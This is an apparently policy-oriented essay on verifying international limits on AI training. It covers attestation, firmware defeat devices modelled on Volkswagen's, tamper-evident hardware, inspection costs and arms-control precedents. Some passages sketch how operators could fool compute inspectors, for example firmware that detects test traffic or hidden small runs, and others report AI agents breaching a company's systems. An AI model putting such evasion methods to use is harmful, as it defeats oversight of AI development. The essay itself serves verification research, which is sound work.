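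Confidential computing has problems besides physical attacks. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google reported a flaw in AMD's signature check in February 2025 that let malicious low-level code load. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's confidential mode hides nearly all of the chip's control registers from the host computer, but they could still read values from 1,042 fields, most of which no public document explains.

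Security can be improved. Baker and colleagues note that users could often bypass secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods no longer work on an updated phone. They recommend putting a small, separate security unit on each chip, with an open design that outside experts can try to break before production. But fixing a hardware flaw usually requires replacing the hardware, and they estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

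Attestation is still worth having because forging its reports takes more skill, more accomplices and more time than editing a log. A failed check gives inspectors something definite for the operator to explain, but a passed check is weak evidence if a hostile state has held the machine for years.

### The emissions tests that Volkswagen passed

Before AI chips, regulators had to inspect cars whose firmware could defeat the inspection. For years, they measured car emissions in laboratories, with the wheels turning on rollers and the car following a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized this test. According to *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), the engine controller used signs such as time and distance traveled. When the car was not under test, the software disabled some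 emission controls, and in some cases the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Scientific American reported that Volkswagen admitted 11 million of its diesel vehicles had the software.

The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they only showed what a car emitted during the test. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan.

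Researchers then found the cause of the measurements in the code. Contag and colleagues analyzed 926 firmware images for a Bosch engine controller and identified 406 potential "defeat devices", the legal term for such mechanisms. They also found a timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X. European authorities were already investigating its maker because road tests had shown much higher emissions than the official tests. Contag and colleagues had no source code and worked from the installed firmware and from Bosch technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared.

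The division of work between Bosch and the carmakers shows why inspectors need to look at both firmware and settings. Bosch wrote the software, and the carmakers adjusted it for each model by setting constants. An inspector could have found the mechanism by reading Bosch's code, but would also have needed the constants to tell which cars used it. Without the code, the constants would have been numbers with no obvious meaning.

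An operator could fool data center inspectors in the same way if the tests are predictable. Firmware could enforce a bandwidth cap whenever it detected the inspectors' test traffic and lift the cap afterward. Inspectors should measure chips during ordinary work and at times the operator can't predict. Their job would still be harder than the emissions regulators' because a power meter gives only a loose estimate of FLOP, while a sensor in an exhaust pipe directly measures the gas that the law limits.

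### Are records worthless without firmware access?

An inspectorate might argue that it should refuse workload records altogether unless it can also verify the firmware. The argument has four premises:

1. The records and telemetry come from the operator's own machines.
2. Firmware controls what those machines report about their activity.
3. A state can alter the firmware on hardware it holds, or persuade the maker to do so.
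4. Inspectors have no other way to discover that a report is false.

If all four are true, records without firmware access are worth no more than the operator's word.

The first premise is largely correct. The second is true of telemetry but not of the job list. An operator can give a training run a false name even on machines with perfect firmware, so firmware access alone could not make the records reliable. The third is plausible. Secure boot makes altered firmware harder to install, but the work on physical attacks gives little reason to think it would stop a determined state. The chip's maker may also be subject to that state's laws.

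The fourth premise is the weak one. A trusted cluster that repeats a sample of declared work uses none of the suspect chips. Altered firmware can produce a false log, but it can't make a wrong answer match the recomputed one. The inspectors' own chip counts, current sensors and network gateway don't depend on the chips' firmware either. Baker and colleagues also argue for separate devices, because a chip designer has to trade security against speed and release dates, while a device built only for verification can put security first.

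This reply refutes the claim that records are worthless, but firmware is still relevant. Methods that work from outside a chip infer what it did, and their margins of error can be wide, as they are for power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that features on the chip could eventually have the smallest margins.

Firmware also affects the figures inspectors use in compute accounting. If altered firmware let the center's chips run 5% faster than declared, the center would gain the equivalent of 1.8 million chip-hours over a year, enough for two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP that wouldn't appear as unexplained time. Inspectors could compare the chips with ones they know, or take a few apart to verify their design. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring clock speed from a chip's electromagnetic signals, but no such method is ready.

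Firmware access matters most when the agreement's limit exists only in firmware, as some of the limits in Article VII of the MIRI draft might. If a site is allowed to operate because its firmware blocks large-scale training, inspectors have to establish that the block works, and recomputing honestly reported jobs would not test that. Inspectors would need to verify the firmware or replace the limit with a physical one.

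### Adding a device instead of trusting the chip

Inspectors could also leave the existing firmware alone and add hardware that both sides trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls such systems FlexHEGs. Each has a guarantee processor, which monitors an AI chip's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which reveals or resists tampering. The design would be open so that each government could look for hidden functions. The rules could change only with the approval of parties named in advance.

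In the strongest version, the processor sits in the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so it can check or block the data without relying on the chip's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe how such devices could together count the FLOP used in a training run across many chips. For verification, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering when inspectors examine it. To guarantee future behavior, it would also have to disable the chip permanently if someone broke in.

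| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into new chips | Best security and access to data | Needs the chip maker and takes years |
| Add it to existing chips | Works with hardware already in use | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
| Update existing firmware | Fastest of the three | Depends on the chip's present security |

A firmware update is the least useful option against a state, because it has all the weaknesses of existing chips. A retrofit looks more useful. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that contains the guarantee processor. The card would miss traffic that stays inside a server, but training within a single server is slow enough to be a smaller worry. At the inference center, technicians would have to open and refit 512 servers, and inspectors would have to check for any other connections between the servers.

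Building the device into new chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that protected chips would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that began in April 2025, when they published, would reach that point between the end of 2028 and early 2033. This is optimistic under the MIRI draft, because the estimate assumes that older chips stop mattering once they are too slow for the largest models. Those chips would still be fast enough to break a limit of 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

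Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. At the time they had a power-measurement prototype and a list of research projects for the remaining parts, including the enclosure, the processor and the automatic checking of rules. In June 2026 Gloria Z still considered custom hardware further from production than the confidential computing that companies already sell. Commercial demand for private AI services is improving confidential computing, but customers of those services have little reason to pay for protection against a government that owns the building. States that want such protection will probably have to fund it themselves.

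## What operators and states would give away

Recomputing an hour of the inference center's work exposes customers' prompts and the model's parameters, while counting its chips exposes neither. Each further kind of access means giving something up, and the loss often falls on someone other than the government that signs the agreement.

Disclosing information does commercial harm if it helps a rival company compete, security harm if it helps an attacker break into, sabotage or bomb a site, and intelligence harm if it shows a foreign government what a state knows, plans or can do. Baker and colleagues write that verification has historically had to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. Negotiators may therefore give up company secrets more readily than military ones, although the companies will lobby against it.

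| What inspectors see | What a rival or enemy could learn | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, racks and buildings | Capacity, location and layout | Security | Host state and operator |
| Job sizes and times | Scale and timing of model development, customer demand | Commercial | Operator |
| Configurations | Engineering methods, and ways into the network | Commercial and security | Operator |
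| Firmware code | Weaknesses in the devices | Security | Chip maker and everyone who uses the chips |
| Prompts and answers | Customers' own secrets | Commercial, sometimes intelligence | Customers |
| Training code and data | How to build the model | Commercial and intelligence | Operator and its home state |
| Saved models | The product itself | All three | Operator and its home state |
| Military work | What the armed forces can do | Intelligence | Host state |

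### Capacity and location

A rival that knows an operator's chip count knows the upper limit on what the operator can train and how many customers it can serve. The locations of large sites are hardly secret, since satellites can already find data centers above about 10 megawatts. Serial numbers may be more sensitive than the chip count, because they could show when an operator bought its chips and from whom. A Chinese operator with restricted American chips would give US investigators evidence of smuggling.

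The inspectorate's register would also attract hackers. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Villasenor (2025) makes this argument about a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The order would have required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters and how they protected certain models' weights. Villasenor expected state-sponsored hackers to attack such a database immediately and probably succeed. An agreement could keep descriptions of security measures out of the register, since these would help hackers most and inspectors don't need them to count chips.

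### One month of job records without names

Suppose a developer has a permit to train a model at a site with 4,096 H100s. The developer gives inspectors the scheduler's list of jobs for a 30-day month, with job and account names removed, and a rival company gets a copy. The entries here are invented.

| Days | Chips per job | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 8 to 64 | 600 jobs of a few hours each |
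| 7–22 | 2,048 | Five jobs in a row, 14 days of running time in total, with a two-day gap after the third |
| 7–22 | 4 | 40 short jobs after every 12 hours of the large jobs |
| 23–29 | 256 | Many jobs of about six hours |
| 30 | 1,024 | One job, still running at the end of the month |

The rival would probably read the first week as experiments, the 2,048-chip jobs as a training run and the four-chip jobs as tests of its checkpoints. The size of the run follows from the list:

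2,048 chips × 336 hours ≈ 688,000 chip-hours ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization

Dividing the training compute by 6 gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, about 1.6 × 10²³. That fits 70 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, or 35 billion parameters and 4.7 trillion tokens. The tests narrow the range a little. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, so at 16-bit precision the model can't have more than about 160 billion parameters.

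The list also reveals the schedule. The two-day gap suggests the run went wrong, and the 256-chip jobs look like post-training. By day 30 the company seems to be setting up a service for the new model, so the rival could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. Next month's list would show how many chips the service needed, and so roughly how popular it was. The rival still wouldn't know how the model works, what data went into it or whether it is any good.

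Removing job names gives limited protection, because different kinds of work differ so much in size. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that pretraining, the first large training run of a model, made up 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of chip time in one cluster, and 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of chip time in another. Pretraining jobs often used more than 100 chips, while evaluations typically used fewer than four. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a more recent project in which jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3% of the total and took 73.3% of the chip time. Duration is a poorer clue, since fewer than 5% of the jobs in the 2024 data lasted longer than a day. The researchers in the 2024 study had job names to help sort the jobs, so they didn't test how well a rival could sort them without names, but the difference in chip counts would be hard to miss.

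Companies have occasionally published such records. *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* (Wilkes, 2020) reports that Google released 29 days of them from one cluster, including every job submission and scheduling decision in May 2011. Google was careful about the release. Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein warn in *Obfuscatory obscanturism* that publishing such records can accidentally disclose confidential information, and they describe a systematic way to obscure the records first. Even the rate of customers' requests can be confidential, and *Simple is Better* (2026) rescaled it for that reason in one set of records from Alibaba's cloud service. Inspectors would need current records from every cluster, which is much more than Google published.

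A ban on training large models would make some of these disclosures less damaging. A rival would gain little from knowing how a competitor used to schedule its training runs, and the inference center's workload list would mostly show demand. But technical secrets would keep more of their value, because a state that left the agreement could use them right away.

### Settings and firmware

Configurations show how engineers get more work from their chips. If a rival with 100,000 H100s learned settings that raised its utilization from 40% to 44%, it would gain the work of 10,000 extra chips, which would have cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. The real gain would probably be smaller, since settings that suit one network may not suit another. The same files list user permissions and network connections, which an intruder would also want to know.

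Sharing firmware code gives away far more than attestation does, and it could harm many parties that have no part in the inspection. A flaw that a Chinese inspector found in NVIDIA's code would exist wherever the same chips and firmware are in use, including data centers in countries that never signed the agreement. Finding flaws once took scarce experts, but AI now does much of this work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026) reports that security researchers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, felt "vertigo" after they used Anthropic's Mythos model on their code. A government with a copy of a chip's firmware could have a model search all of it for flaws. Chip makers can run the same search first and fix what they find, except in the parts of a chip that nobody can update.

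### Code, data and the model itself

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told US senators in April 2026 that trained models are AI companies' "crown jewels" (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, and can then develop the model further. The owner can't make the weights secret again, whereas a leaked launch date is worthless after the launch.

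Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, so guards and slow network links give them some protection. Algorithmic secrets, meaning private knowledge of how to design and train models, may fit in a single sentence of an internal message, which an inspector with read-only access can easily remember. Rules against copying files would therefore protect the weights much better than the methods used to produce them.

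Toner also argues that most of what the US government needs to know about AI companies, such as safety test results, hardly overlaps with their trade secrets. The information needed to verify a training limit overlaps more, because recomputation uses the companies' code, data and checkpoints.

### Customers and armed forces

Customers would lose some confidentiality without having any say in the agreement. A law firm's prompts may contain its clients' secrets, and a software company's may contain its source code. Some customers want their AI provider to keep no copy of their prompts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that combines zero data retention with automatic monitoring for misuse. Recomputation is incompatible with zero retention, because the operator has to store prompts in case inspectors choose them.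 An agreement could exempt such customers, but if the exemption covered even a tenth of the inference center's chips, those chips could exceed the post-training limit in a week.

Military and intelligence work is the hardest case, and some of it takes place outside military bases. An Associated Press story published by KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, describes tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The records of such a test could show how to break into America's most sensitive computers. No US government would let Chinese inspectors read them, even if it were willing to expose the company's trade secrets. Separate facilities for government work would help, but inspectors would then need another way to account for the chips there.

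### Whole-lab inspection

Most verification research tries to keep these losses small. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose accepting them. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and they call their plan whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies in both countries, and would also have read-only access to:

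- corporate communications
- work logs
- code repositories
- compute telemetry

Inspectors could see about as much as a company's head of security but couldn't operate anything. They could stand beside engineers at work, question them, inspect the hardware and have AI systems search the files for signs of a violation.

Access to code, messages and staff would deal with several problems that narrower inspections can't. If inspectors doubted that a job was really a chat service, they could read the code it ran and the messages its engineers sent that week, then ask the engineers about it. They could also find out what a job was for. Choussat and Khoja want to restrict the use of AI to automate AI research and to limit which abilities post-training may improve, and inspectors can't verify compliance with either rule from chip-hours alone.

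Operators and states would disclose most of what the table above lists. Inspectors would not read model weights, but they would read code and the internal messages where algorithmic secrets turn up. Choussat and Khoja think this is acceptable because companies already keep the necessary logs, inspectors could make sense of them, rivals steal the secrets anyway, and chip tracking would expose any project hidden from the inspectors.

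### The logs companies already keep

Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments and jobs. Giving inspectors access might then take little more than new read-only accounts.

But companies keep these logs for their own use, and people behave differently once a foreign government is reading them. Engineers could discuss a forbidden run in person or on private phones. A state could order a company to set up a second, unlogged system and threaten anyone who mentioned it.

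The best reply to the concern that operators could falsify records is that the false records would all have to agree. A large training run needs data, code, chips and people for weeks or months, and each leaves traces in a different place. Inspectors can compare staff messages with the code, the code with the telemetry, and the telemetry with readings from their own power meters, so one engineer's mistake could expose the deception.

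This is more convincing for larger runs. Hundreds of employees would find it very hard to hide months of work from inspectors in the same building. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes 17 hours on the inference center's chips, and a handful of security-cleared engineers might manage to hide it. Whole-lab inspection therefore suits a ban on the largest runs better than it suits the limits in the MIRI draft.

### Reading the logs

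An AI company produces far more messages and code than a team of inspectors could read. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside. The company could have trained its own agents to overlook certain things. Outside agents avoid that problem, but the company would have to trust the computers on which they process its secrets.

Inspectors could reduce the work by starting with the jobs that use the most computing, as Choussat and Khoja also propose. In the scheduler data from one of the two clusters in the 2024 study, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but 94% of chip time. Examining only those jobs may be enough to enforce a ban on very large runs. But if the inference center's work followed the same pattern, the remaining 6% of chip time would come to 2.2 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 30 runs of 10²³ FLOP, so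 inspectors would still have to sample the small jobs.

Inspectors would also have to understand what they read. Someone who can tell a permitted software fix from a forbidden research advance could probably get a job at an AI company. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

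### Inspectors' next jobs

The pay gap makes inspectors hard to recruit and creates a risk when they leave. An inspector who has spent years reading one company's code would be valuable to its competitors. An inspector who hopes to work for the company under inspection has a reason to be lenient. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives skilled people away. Under the same rule, every AI inspector would know from the start that they would later need another job.

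Money could solve part of this. Paying 280 inspectors, as many as the IAEA had in 2021, $1 million a year each would cost $280 million a year. That is about the price of 9,000 H100s, which is small for an industry this size. The inspectorate could also pay departing inspectors to stay out of the industry for two years. With seven-year terms, about 40 would leave each year, so about 80 would be receiving these payments at any time, adding $80 million a year. Two years might be long enough for many secrets to become outdated, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months.

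Such rules work best for employees of an international body. Choussat and Khoja describe whole-lab inspection as an arrangement between two states, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in bilateral treaties the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Under such an arrangement, a Chinese inspector at an American company would already work for the rival government. A ban on later employment wouldn't stop that inspector from reporting home during the inspection, and American courts could do little about it afterward.

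People with licensed access can also cause leaks by accident. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organizations, but outsiders reportedly gained access anyway. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a security specialist who said it took only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess. Every inspector's account and laptop would give outsiders, including countries outside the agreement, another possible way in.

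### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would learn little that rival states can't already steal. Employees change companies, publish research and post discoveries on internal chat systems. A government can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or tamper with hardware before delivery.

There is good evidence of leaks, and Toner lists several. In 2023 an attacker entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

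Another case followed in October, when the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it cut off their access the same day. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and going through a supplier's.

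The two companies disagree about how serious this was. The case supports half of the claim about whole-lab inspection. A startup only months old reached internal messages, where Toner expects to find algorithmic secrets, and an intelligence agency has more time, more people and fewer scruples. But the agents did not get the code, which inspectors would be allowed to read, or the model.

Rivals' behavior also suggests that they can't simply steal model weights. According to Toner, Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. This technique, distillation, can speed up parts of development but can't reproduce a whole model. A company that already had the weights would have had little reason to go to this trouble.

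### Occasional theft and continuous access

Permission to read everything is worth more than a series of thefts, even if every kind of secret leaks sometimes. A thief takes what is within reach, and the victim can close the gap, as Anthropic did within a day. Inspectors would see new work as it happened, for as long as the agreement lasted. They could also ask an engineer why a method works. Toner counts practical know-how among the algorithmic secrets, and a stolen file may leave it out.

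The company could also lose legal protection. Villasenor quotes the federal definition of a trade secret, which covers information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that had opened its code to a foreign government might struggle to prove in a later lawsuit that it had taken such measures. Governments could address this by stating in the agreement that inspection doesn't count as disclosure, much as courts use protective orders in trials involving trade secrets. That would help against a domestic competitor but not against a foreign state.

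Defenders of the proposal can reasonably answer that espionage can also be continuous, since a well-placed insider may go unnoticed for years, and that the access is mutual, so each side gains some of what it loses. But the exchange may be unequal, because the country that is ahead has more to lose. Villasenor makes a similar point about regulation, warning that officials outside the United States may care less about damage to American companies' secrets. Toner's testimony suggests that the United States would still gain something, since she describes Chinese AI researchers as innovative.

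On balance, the likelihood of theft is a good reason to worry less about showing inspectors job records and some internal messages, a weaker reason to open code repositories, and no reason to hand over weights. If the agreement failed after several years of whole-lab inspection, both states would know each other's best methods, and either could start racing with them at once.

### Hidden and classified projects

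Opening the known companies to inspectors achieves little if a state trains its models somewhere else. Choussat and Khoja answer that a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and that chip factories are very hard to hide. Auditors could compare the makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for gaps.

Whether auditing past chip sales works depends on how many missing chips would matter. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the 15 million or so delivered by late 2025. Auditors might notice that many missing, though smuggling and incomplete sales records would make it harder. But 4,096 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, and an audit is unlikely to be exact enough to detect a gap that small, which is less than 0.03% of the total.

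A state might also refuse to open a known site. In the comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that inspectors would have no access to classified sites and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. The reply was that chip tracking would still show where the computing power was. Other states could then treat the refusal as grounds for pressure or even sabotage, as they have with nuclear enrichment plants.

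This may deter some cheating, but it replaces verification with a threat. The other side would still not know what the classified chips were doing, and would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state's data center on suspicion alone. The United States and China both have legitimate reasons to run AI on classified systems, so each would probably refuse some requests even if it were obeying the agreement. They would have to settle in advance how many chips may be off limits to inspectors, and keep that number small enough that the agreement could survive even if all of those chips were used for training.

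## How much access states have accepted before

Governments have argued for about a century over what to show each other's inspectors. Most of those negotiations failed, in part because governments feared both cheating and what honest inspectors would learn.

### Enough access to deter cheating, and no more

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the fact that a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere. It refuses because the inspectors would see other things too. An agreement therefore needs enough access to make cheating too risky to try. But the inspecting government must not learn so much that it would gain more from using the information, in a war or an arms race, than from keeping the agreement:

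least access that deters cheating ≤ most access the host can safely allow

In Coe and Vaynman's model, no level of access will satisfy both governments if the left side is larger than the right. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the right side would have no limit, and a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

How much access inspectors need at data centers depends heavily on the training limit. Verifying the limits in the MIRI draft takes detailed records, while a chip count would nearly be enough to verify a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments that can't agree on access could therefore raise the limit, but they would then permit training that the MIRI draft treats as too dangerous.

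Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies and reporters could watch the construction. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, since the same factories could make civilian and military planes, but Britain refused inspections. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but its work, like an aircraft factory's output, is hard to classify.

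Iraq shows how a refusal to allow inspections can be misread. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had concealed the programs and also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A state that closes a classified data center to inspectors could likewise be hiding an illegal training run or protecting something unrelated.

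Governments can change their minds about which inspections are safe, as the United States did while negotiating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realized that the United States couldn't accept them itself. They settled for continuous monitoring of one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

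Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This slightly complicates Coe and Vaynman's theory, because much of their evidence for how dangerous an inspection would be is what officials said at the time, and officials may exaggerate. AI companies have the same incentive to exaggerate the danger. The Soviets changed their minds under a new leader, which fits Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, the book argues that domestic political changes such as leadership transitions can make arms control possible.

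### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

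A rough example supports Daley's point. Suppose seismologists recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. They would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but there is no seismological reason to call seven inspections adequate and three inadequate. If inspectors sample workload records, governments will likewise have to decide whether a 95% chance of catching a hidden run is enough or whether they need 99%.

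Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China, under which each would declare large training runs in advance. Better analysis would help inspectors detect an undeclared run, but it would also help them infer things the agreement was never meant to reveal. A series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Inspectors could keep the data and analyze it again years later with stronger AI, so the host has to consider what future systems might find.

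This could make agreement harder as the technology improves. A host that fears such inferences will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which takes more intrusive access to meet. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of the test ban similarly emphasized the assumptions that made this look easiest.

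Daley's proposed remedy is filterability, which means designing each monitoring channel to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the host check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a state.

The argument is plausible, but Daley doesn't give a case in which better analysis caused a negotiation to fail. By contrast, Coe and Vaynman argue that the SALT I talks succeeded, after a similar attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, because satellites had made the missiles easier to count. The difference may be that satellites need no permission, whereas a host can respond to better analysis of its job records by refusing to hand them over. Daley's warning therefore applies more to records than to observation from outside.

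### Nuclear material accounts

The longest experience with inspecting records comes from the IAEA. Its standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s and applies to countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Operators must keep two kinds of records for at least five years. Accounting records list every receipt, shipment, loss and measurement of nuclear material. Operating records explain the figures, for example with the calibration of tanks and the results of sample analyses. Inspectors read both and compare them with their own measurements:

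unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Compute accounting follows the same logic as nuclear material accounting and has the same weakness at large sites. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so accounts alone couldn't rule out the loss of ten bombs' worth. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking.

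INFCIRC/153 restricts the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. Inspectors can examine especially sensitive designs on the host's premises, without taking copies away. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the process. Cankaya's pods use much the same idea for computing, with a monitored link around each group of chips. In 1983 several countries with centrifuge technology agreed to let the IAEA visit their uranium enrichment halls at short notice. Inspectors could look for forbidden changes in the pipework without learning how the centrifuges worked.

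Governments accepted nuclear inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and assurance about their neighbors' nuclear programs. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage against American and British ones. In 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection, although as nuclear powers they had no obligation to.

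The records proved useful when inspectors could test them against physical evidence. In 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea didn't match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. Inspections had a different gap in Iraq, which had built a secret program alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

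The 2015 agreement with Iran went further at civilian plants. Coe and Vaynman note, however, that it did not provide for monitoring the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. They suggest that Iran could not safely have accepted more, because inspectors at those bases might have identified targets for an attack. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and the inspectors left. Even years of well-kept records can't show where material has gone after inspectors lose access.

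### Missile telemetry

During test flights, missiles broadcast data about their performance, known as telemetry, including their acceleration in each stage of the flight. The United States and the Soviet Union had long intercepted each other's telemetry. When the Soviet Union began to encrypt more of its telemetry, American analysts lost a way to check what new Soviet missiles could do. The 1979 SALT II treaty banned encryption that impeded verification, but the two sides disagreed about which encryption the ban covered.

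The 1991 START treaty replaced that vague rule. With narrow exceptions, each side had to broadcast all its telemetry unencrypted, then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The other side could use this data to check how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released, but it still didn't get the warheads' design or the missile's blueprints.

This was easier to accept because the exchange was mutual and partly restored access that each side had once had through its own antennas. Each side could also use those antennas to check the recordings, much as inspectors could check an operator's power records with their own meter.

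The successor treaty, New START, was much less demanding. From 2011 each side provided recordings of no more than five launches a year and chose the launches itself. Russia was testing more new missiles than the United States, so a full exchange would have revealed more about Russian weapons. New START no longer limited how much a missile could carry, so negotiators could treat the recordings mainly as a gesture of openness. A limit on AI training couldn't be verified this way, because the inference center's operator would choose to show only segments of its work that complied.

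The exchange ended when the political relationship broke down. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty had already been extended for five years in February 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes, and could not be extended again. It expired in February 2026.

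### Chemical plants with the computers logged off

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers many ordinary factories because they handle chemicals that could be turned into weapons. Inspectors' access to records depends on the chemical. At plants with the more dangerous industrial chemicals, they see records that show whether production matched the declaration and whether any of the chemical went missing. At plants with more widely traded chemicals, they see records only if they and the host agree that the records would help.

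Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The host can then use managed access, which the convention's inspection rules describe in practical detail. It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their traces are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all

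A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

Chemical companies helped negotiators design these rules and took part in trial inspections. They also had a commercial reason to support the convention, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The US Congress still added protections in a 1998 law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

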